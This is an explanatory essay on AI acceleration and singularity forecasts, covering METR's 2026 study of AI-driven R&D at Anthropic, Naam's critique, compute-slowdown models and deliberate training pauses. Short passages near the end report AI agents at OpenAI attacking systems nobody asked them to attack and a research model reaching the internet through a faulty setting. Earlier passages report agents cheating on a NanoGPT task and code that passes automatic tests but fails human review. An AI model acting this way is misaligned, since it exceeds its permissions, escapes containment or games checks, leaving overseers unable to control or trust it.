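In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may improve quickly and matter as much as electricity or the internet. But they distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the changes in work and law that let people use those products well. They expect the changes in work and law to take decades.

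Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty years later, after they had redesigned their factories so that each machine could have its own motor. Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so doctors had already recognized some of the cases it flagged.

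Many people use a new technology long before it changes much of their work. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world also limits how fast AI can improve, because some skills require practice in real conditions. For example, self-driving car companies can collect experience on public roads only as fast as safety allows.

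Slow adoption would soften the effects of AI in hospitals, courts and factories. It would do much less to limit an explosion in AI research, because a company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or rebuilding a factory. People who expect a singularity also expect very capable AI to help with adoption, by redesigning workplaces and teaching people how to use it.

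In a 2025 article, Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They also agreed that strong AGI built and deployed within a few years would not be normal, which puts that case outside Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Both sides thought most existing benchmarks would probably be solved soon, so high scores on them should not change either side's mind very much.

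### Forecasts of the inevitable

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini object more to the confidence of these forecasts than to their content. They trace the idea of a singularity to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904, Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025.

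Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who calls AGI and its effects inevitable must be certain of three things: that intelligence can exist outside biology, that long-term historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Technical knowledge of today's AI cannot settle any of these. If someone is 90% sure of each and treats them as independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%.

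A believer in the singularity can accept the 73% figure. Bostrom, whom Fisher and Severini count among the more cautious believers, says that these outcomes are likely, not certain, and Fisher and Severini concede that arguments for this weaker claim can succeed. Their criticism also applies to sceptics such as Modis, who fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

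They also warn that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. Governments and companies that think someone is bound to build it have a strong reason to build it first. Such a race could bring AGI closer by funding many more researchers and computers, but it would not change how quickly improvements get harder to find.

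## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies now use AI in their own research, and people disagree about how much faster this makes them. On 5 November 2026, METR, which tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was probably improving them about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff used AI. Also in November, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that AI is much worse at real research than its test scores suggest.

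### Time horizons and capabilities indices

To estimate an AI system's time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the system attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls.

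A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two horizons imply a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed on 43% of eight-hour tasks and 95% of two-minute tasks. If the curve held for even shorter tasks, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds.

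A capabilities index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. The research institute Epoch AI, which publishes the best-known index, the ECI, assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. AECI is Anthropic's own version.

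The points on such an index have no natural meaning, so "twice as fast" assumes that each point represents the same amount of progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that allows a rough check: the 80% time horizon has doubled with each rise of five ECI points. If the index rose 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At 1.9 times that pace, it would double about every two months.

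Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. The post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that time horizons doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. Epoch's index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, when AI wrote very little of the code at AI companies. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, so the recent doubling of pace is in addition to the earlier one.

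### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was helping. They also held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

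METR estimated that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By that estimate, Anthropic made about two years' progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. Considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but said they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can grade.

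The estimate depends heavily on which models and benchmarks go into it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic's earlier rate of progress was 36% higher than its scores suggest, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 is actually 1.4.

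A single jump could also look like a faster trend. If an index normally rises 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, the index rises 19 points that year, or 1.9 times the normal amount, even if it rises only 10 the next year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, scored well above the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that this might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up with its competitors or used an unusually large amount of computing power.

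METR's study weakens two of these explanations. It included several newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5, so the fast progress seems to have continued after Mythos. METR was also confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not started growing faster, though its continued growth presumably still contributed to progress. The study does much less to rule out catching up.

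METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI adds another 0.8 times the earlier pace. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the earlier one, AI adds just 0.24.

### The missing evidence

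Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

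Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full reply. He defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His agreement is weak support for METR's conclusions, since he works for the company and knew the same data.

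Anthropic had already reached a similar figure. In its public report in August, it estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

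The exact number matters because Anthropic uses the speed of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

### Why a twelvefold gain is weak evidence

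Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is different from a gain for the whole company.

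People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which it randomly decided whether experienced developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them faster. The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of AI, but the trial still shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

By February 2026, METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to join its newer trial because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate AI's benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

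Surveys avoid some of these difficulties, and METR (2026) regards them as a flawed but useful addition to other evidence. In its own survey, METR asks separately how much faster people work and how much more value they produce. Someone who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of twelve works twelve times as fast, but produces very little extra value if nobody needed the chart.

Anthropic's surveys have attracted criticism before. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) said that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for publicizing a fourfold gain without making clear what the figure meant or how the company had measured it.

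Even if every researcher really became 12 times as productive, the company would not develop AI 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computers for experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, 12 times as much research labour makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and the rest continues at its old pace, overall progress becomes about 1.55 times as fast.

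The same calculation raises a doubt about METR's estimate. For AI to make the overall pace 1.8 times as fast, software progress would have to be 2.6 times as fast, which would take about 24 times as much research labour. Even the gain that staff reported is only half that. Either extra labour helps more than Davidson and Houlden assume, or AI has contributed less than METR thinks.

### More code and more delegation

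Company records are harder to exaggerate than opinions. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's products and internal systems, and that contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Code is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that this increase implied that each researcher's total output had more than doubled. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. As a simple model, suppose a researcher spends half the time coding, and output is proportional to the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises 2.8 times. If coding instead takes a third of the time and has a third of the weight, output exactly doubles.

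If every project instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code they could use. Most of the extra code from an eightfold rise would then have little value. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his modelling and conclusion.

Anthropic also tries to measure how much research it has handed over to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates that if the trend continues, Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and be close to doing all of it by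 the end of that year. Six months is a very short period to extrapolate from, and the last tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first.

In the interviews, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. It was making few fully independent contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more.

### Naam's case from real research tasks

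Naam's main objection is that benchmarks measure the wrong kind of work. Their designers need tasks that a computer can grade as a success or failure, but real research is messier. METR had already seen this problem on a small scale when it had an AI agent attempt some of the software tasks from its early 2025 trial. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

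In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly data on how often AI succeeded at its researchers' tasks, grouped by task length, which made a better comparison possible. Google published similar data for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. In November OpenAI extended its series to October and revised its method. Naam calculated from these data that the task length at which AI succeeded 80% of the time was only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

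He calculated that estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's time horizons would have put the 80% horizon at nearly nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which was 41 times too long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Part of the difference arises because METR timed programmers with general skills. A specialist, such as a company's own researcher, might do the same task up to ten times as fast. But even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a 3.3-fold gap at OpenAI and a 4.1-fold gap at Google.

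A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the delay is about twenty months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose much more slowly than either METR's trend or the forecast in *AI 2027*. If this continues, the delay will keep growing beyond twenty months.

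But a trend is hard to establish from five months at one company. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to try harder problems as AI improves. If they gave a better model harder 30-minute tasks, its success rate might not rise. A fixed set of real tasks would avoid this problem, but those tasks could eventually leak into the models' training data.

A test of AI agents' ability to do research independently also gives some support to Naam. METR's "expenditure horizon" measures how much can be spent on an AI agent before people become the better value. One test used a public competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. The agents' expenditure horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, according to The Decoder, while people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of effort into the competition. Most of the agents' improvements were small adjustments,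 and some worked only by cheating. The study did not include the strongest models of summer 2026, so it provides little evidence about progress since then.

### Extra spending as the explanation

Progress can also speed up because companies put more resources into it. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the recent acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

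This need not contradict METR's finding about computing power, which covered only the computers used for training. A company can also hire more researchers, buy better training data or run more experiments. METR listed causes other than AI among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration.

When a company pays to run thousands of AI agents, an economist may record the cost as an extra input, while METR would count the agents' work as a contribution from AI. If the spending Imas and Garicano counted includes such payments, the same agents could explain both results.

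How long the speedup can last depends on whether it comes from more spending or from better AI. A company that has sped up by spending more has to keep increasing its spending to maintain its new pace, and eventually it will run out of money or people to hire. Better AI can do more research for the same money, so progress could keep accelerating even if the research budget stopped growing.

### Unreliable help and faster progress

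AI can save a lot of time even if it fails at most long tasks. If success on OpenAI's tasks falls with length as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies a 50% horizon of nearly three hours and a 35% success rate on eight-hour tasks. Suppose a researcher gives AI every eight-hour task, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. The average task then takes 0.5 + 0.65 × 8 = 5.7 hours instead of eight, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast.

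This only works when checking is quick. If it takes four hours to find out whether the AI has succeeded, the average rises to 9.2 hours and the researcher would finish sooner without the AI. Researchers can also correct AI along the way, so it can be useful long before it can work alone. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported in September.

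METR and Naam could therefore both be right about what they measured. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, while Naam estimated the length of tasks that AI could do reliably at two other companies. A company's models could start improving twice as fast and still be unreliable on tasks longer than 16 minutes.

Naam and METR still disagree about how much the rise in benchmark scores means for real research. If Naam is right about the slow growth at OpenAI, a doubling in AECI's growth rate may correspond to a much smaller acceleration in the abilities needed to design better AI. METR accepts that AECI may exaggerate the improvement because it focuses on tasks with checkable answers. But METR also saw signs that AECI had sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

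### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A company can move faster for a while by handing more work to AI, but that doesn't mean its progress will keep accelerating. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models whether the feedback from AI speeding up its own development could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

In the simple model, the answer depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1, and the existing estimates do not settle this. Davidson and Houlden's range for AI software runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Using their median value for the other constants, and assuming that AI does all the research with a fixed supply of computers, this is how the pace would change:

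| Returns to research (r) | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a doubling after ten more, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 23 times as long |
| 0.7 | 9% longer | 2.4 times as long |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 29% shorter |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 78% shorter |

A doubling in Anthropic's pace is compatible with every row, because a large increase in AI labour could cause it even if r were 0.4. To estimate r, researchers would need to compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort over several years. METR saw Anthropic's data on algorithms and staff numbers, and the company could make a better estimate possible by publishing that data.

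METR saw no evidence that a serious shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Even a year without bottlenecks would be weak evidence that r is above 1, since returns can diminish without anything running out.

### Measurements to watch in 2027

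The next year should make it easier to tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one:

| Measurement | If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development | If the gain was temporary or came mainly from spending |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI, including unreleased models | Stays near twice the old rate or rises further | Falls back towards the old rate |
| Growth of other companies' scores | Speeds up where researchers rely heavily on AI | Speeds up mainly where companies are catching up or spending more |
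| Software progress for a given number of staff and computers | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| 80% time horizon on real research tasks | Doubles every few months | Continues to fall behind the benchmark trend |
| Expenditure horizon on AI research | Rises far above a few thousand dollars | Stays far below what people spend on similar work |

The third measurement is the most useful for separating AI's contribution from extra spending, but it needs records that companies rarely publish. It should count the computers used for experiments and for running AI agents as well as those used for training. Otherwise a company could buy ten times as many agents and report the result as an increase in efficiency.

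Evidence from outside the companies would help too. Cunningham and Nate Rush have used public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration since language models came into use. A lasting rise in new algorithms would be especially relevant because better algorithms help improve AI, whereas discoveries in mathematics could speed up without making AI research faster.

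An AI company could measure AI's contribution more directly with a controlled trial. Developers may refuse to work without AI, but the company could randomly assign some teams its newest model and others the model from a year earlier, giving every team the same budget for experiments. If the teams with the newest model made much faster progress on problems they had all agreed to work on, the better model would clearly be speeding up research. If they only wrote more code and felt more productive, Anthropic's acceleration would probably have some other cause.

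## What becomes of each forecast if progress slows

If AI improves much more slowly in 2028 than it did in 2026, how much this counts against a forecast depends on the cause. Companies might stop increasing what they spend on computers and staff. They might keep spending more but get less for it, because improvements have become harder to find. Perhaps nobody will ever work out how to write software that does everything a mind does, however fast the hardware. Or companies and governments might deliberately slow AI down.

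Test scores would look much the same in all four cases, so telling them apart also requires data on spending and computing power. If these level off and scores slow with them, that is the likely cause. If they keep growing but scores slow down, research is yielding less. In a deliberate slowdown, companies have money and chips that they choose not to use. Software that will never work is the hardest to recognise, because a problem that needs another ten years looks just like one that nobody will ever solve.

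### Which forecasts survive

A delay makes a forecaster's date wrong, but the reasoning behind the date may still be right. The main forecasts would fare very differently:

| Forecast | Inputs grow more slowly | Research yields less | The software never works | People slow it on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 | Makes the dates too early | Makes the dates too early | Refutes it | Makes the dates too early |
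| Intelligence explosion in software | Delays its start | Refutes it if r is well below 1 | Refutes it | Delays it |
| Vinge's smarter-than-human minds | Delays it | Delays it | Leaves mainly the biological route | Delays it |
| Whole brain emulation | Delays it | Delays it | Leaves it mostly untouched | Leaves it mostly untouched |
| Bostrom's eventual posthumanity | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched unless the slowdown is worldwide and lasting |

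The forecast of brain emulation would still hold if AI software failed, because emulation copies a mind that already works. Slower progress in hardware would delay it, since it needs cheap computers. Bostrom's forecast has no date, so only something like his permanent plateau would refute it.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity is falling in chips and other fields. This rules out an intelligence explosion only if research effort cannot grow fast enough to make up for the decline. Genewein and colleagues show how much easier it might be to increase research effort with AI researchers. Chip companies took more than forty years to increase theirs 18-fold. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Part of the growth in effective compute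 comes from higher spending, and at a constant budget the same increase would take about two years. The AI researchers would also still have to wait for their experiments.

Genewein and colleagues also give two newer reasons why research might yield less. Developers may run out of good text to train on, although models can produce new data by practising in simulations. Once AI surpasses the people and tests that grade it, developers may also be unable to tell a real improvement from a trick that fools the grader.

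### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge expected a singularity but described what people would see if it didn't happen. In notes for his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He explained a possible failure by supposing that people never figure out how to "do the software".

Big software projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware would be the first to run into trouble, failing more and more spectacularly until companies had to abandon them, however much they had spent. Automation would also cause disasters. Human flight controllers occasionally direct aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. Customers would then stop asking for faster chips that nobody could use properly, so manufacturers would develop them more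 slowly. Moore's law would fail even if chips had not reached any physical limit.

Research on materials eventually stagnates too, partly because scientists no longer get better computers. Data storage keeps improving longest because its structures are simple and regular. People have superb entertainment and huge databases, but no software that can make proper use of the data. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040, a decade after the latest date he had predicted for the Singularity in 1993, still asking where it was.

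In his 2005 talk, Vinge had already advised his audience to work out several scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each, rather than trust any trend extrapolation or single grand projection. In one scenario, "Legacy Software Forever", hardware levels off. Its symptoms included a joke law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, going from a million operations per second to a trillion would only double the software's effectiveness.

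### The symptoms in 2026

| What Vinge expected if the software failed | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software engineers still create the software | AI writes most of the code at major AI companies |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls | Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade |
| Hardware stops improving | Computing power per dollar still grows about 1.5-fold a year |
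| Nobody can exploit the largest databases | Developers train AI on enormous collections of text |
| Machines that assemble objects from molecules never arrive | Nobody has built a general-purpose one |

Of Vinge's symptoms, the one in the first row has most clearly failed to appear. The claim about code comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He has an interest in making AI sound impressive, and engineers still supervise the work. But AI can now also rewrite old software, a task Vinge joked people might finally have time for if progress slowed. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

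He expected large automated systems to fail because their software could not cope with its task. Such systems did fail in 2026, but in a different way, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

The evidence is strong that software can make good use of better hardware. It is much weaker for a singularity, because AI could write a lot of code and still be an ordinary technology.

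A narrower version of the software problem remains possible. AI trained on human writing might combine existing concepts very well but never form fundamentally new ones, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation.

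If they are right, AI could do well on almost every existing test and still fall short of the best scientists. But large groups of AI systems might surpass human organisations by working faster and in greater numbers. An updated list of Vinge's symptoms could include AI that proves thousands of theorems in established fields for many years without opening a new field.

### Three long futures without a singularity

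Vinge also described three scenarios for the next 50,000 years. In "A Return to MADness", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress drives countries back into nuclear confrontation. They fight one "bad afternoon", and the survivors gradually die out. In "The Golden Age", education and good communication help people live wisely, and the population settles at about three billion. In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly suffers disasters and recovers.

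In his notes for *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), Vinge calls the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, reports in its summary that he thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of the three scenarios. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth to protect humanity from such disasters.

Posthuman life could still emerge without a singularity. Vinge thought it reasonable that the species would eventually become something greater, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years. He also recommended research into longer, healthier lives, partly because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to think that far ahead.

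### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a shortage of computing power would delay AI. They assume that an AI system's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use computing power E:

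$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{cE^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

This is the equation for software progress used earlier, but with computing power for experiments in place of research effort. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments both increase their use of computing power at the same rate g, then

$$\text{growth rate of the time horizon} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

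where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when C × A rises by 1%. Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if computing power grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If computing power only doubles each year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months. If the model also includes human researchers, and their number keeps growing at its old rate, halving the growth of computing power cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

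To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms, so their differences come mainly from computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, across a roughly 10,000-fold range. By this measure, better hardware helps far more than it does in Vinge's joke law. But two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of the range.

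OpenAI projects that growth in its spending on computing will slow from about 2028. Given that projection, the model predicts that AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. AI able to complete such tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the work remains when it begins. Suppose rapid growth lasts two more years and progress then continues at a third of its old pace. A milestone three years away at the old pace arrives in five years, two years late. One that was five years away arrives in eleven years, six years late.

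If the slight levelling off is real, the delays are longer. In a version of the model that allows for it, AI that can succeed at one-week tasks half the time arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main version.

The model's biggest limitation is that it rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. In the model, only computing power drives research, so a million AI researchers would make no difference without more computers for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute and that their forecasts would hold only until such an explosion began.

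METR's findings at Anthropic give some reason to doubt the assumption. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled, although its training compute did not start growing faster. The model could explain this only if the yearly growth in computing power for experiments had risen from fourfold to about 70-fold. Even a 30% rise in pace would have required about ninefold growth. These calculations are rough because they treat faster growth in test scores as faster growth in time horizons, but they suggest that extra research labour also mattered.

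### Why the yearly chance of arrival can fall

If AGI depends on reaching some unknown amount of computing power, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much developers increase computing power that year. When growth in computing slows, the hazard rate (the chance that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't already) falls, even though AI is better than ever.

Suppose each tenfold rise in computing power carries a 10% chance of producing AGI, given that it has not arrived already. If computing power grows by a factor of G each year, the chance for the year is

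$$1 - 0.9^{\log_{10} G}$$

| Yearly growth in computing power | Chance of AGI in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.1% | 52% |
| 4 times | 6.1% | 47% |
| 1.5 times | 1.8% | 17% |
| 1.3 times | 1.2% | 11% |

Fourfold growth is roughly the recent rate for the largest training runs, according to figures from Genewein and colleagues. If spending stopped rising, better hardware alone would provide growth of 1.5 times.

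Slower growth in computing power can push a forecast of AGI back by decades, even if the forecaster's belief about how much computing power AGI needs stays the same. If computing power kept growing fivefold a year, the chance of AGI would reach one half after about nine years. If growth fell to 1.3 times a year after four years, the chance would take about 37 years to reach one half.

Better algorithms would make the yearly chance fall less. Suppose the 10% chance applies to each tenfold rise in effective compute instead. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, so the yearly chance is 10%. If spending levels off while hardware keeps improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the yearly chance falls to about 7%. But if algorithmic progress also depends on computing power, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the yearly chance eventually falls to between 3% and 4%.

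The constant 10% is invented too. Someone who thinks AGI needs only slightly more computing power than today's largest systems should give the next tenfold rise a much higher chance of producing it, and later rises a lower chance. For that person, a slowdown just after the next tenfold rise would matter much less than one just before it.

### Money, power and chips

Money is the hardest input to keep increasing at the recent rate. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, it will be about 100 times as high after five years. If AI hardware took half a percent of world output today, spending on it would equal all of world output in under six years. Investment could keep growing at this pace for a few more years, but then its growth has to slow unless AI makes the economy grow enormously.

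Investors were still interested in AI at the end of 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale in November, the largest in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The sale shows how much money was available then, but OpenAI still projected that its computing would grow more slowly after about 2028.

Power supply and construction time may limit how fast AI computing grows, even if money is plentiful. AI companies are building data centres that need a gigawatt or more of electricity, as well as suitable land and water. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in computing would slow because lead times for new capacity were increasing.

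Adding chips does not always increase useful computing proportionally. Chips have to fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another, and as models grow, moving data can take longer than calculating. Genewein and colleagues think this could lead to diminishing returns unless engineers develop new kinds of hardware or faster connections.

They think the recent pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. They consider it equally possible that today's methods will reach their natural limits by then. METR's 12-month outlook for Anthropic is too short to settle which will happen, because the harder limits would probably appear later.

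Even if the best AI systems stopped improving, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Many people could then afford what only the richest companies can afford now. A shortage of money for larger models could delay AGI while AI kept spreading through the rest of the economy.

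### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies deliberately slowed some of their own work in 2026. In September, an OpenAI research model got onto the internet by exploiting a faulty setting, and the company halted the training of its strongest models in response. It strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

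On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The delay is at least six weeks. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues and should make up some of the lost time.

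The same announcement included a rule that could matter more in the long run, though for now it is an experiment at one company. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve future models. If a new generation takes six months, the wait adds only about 8% to that time. In an intelligence explosion, the effect would be much larger, because the wait would allow at most 26 generations a year.

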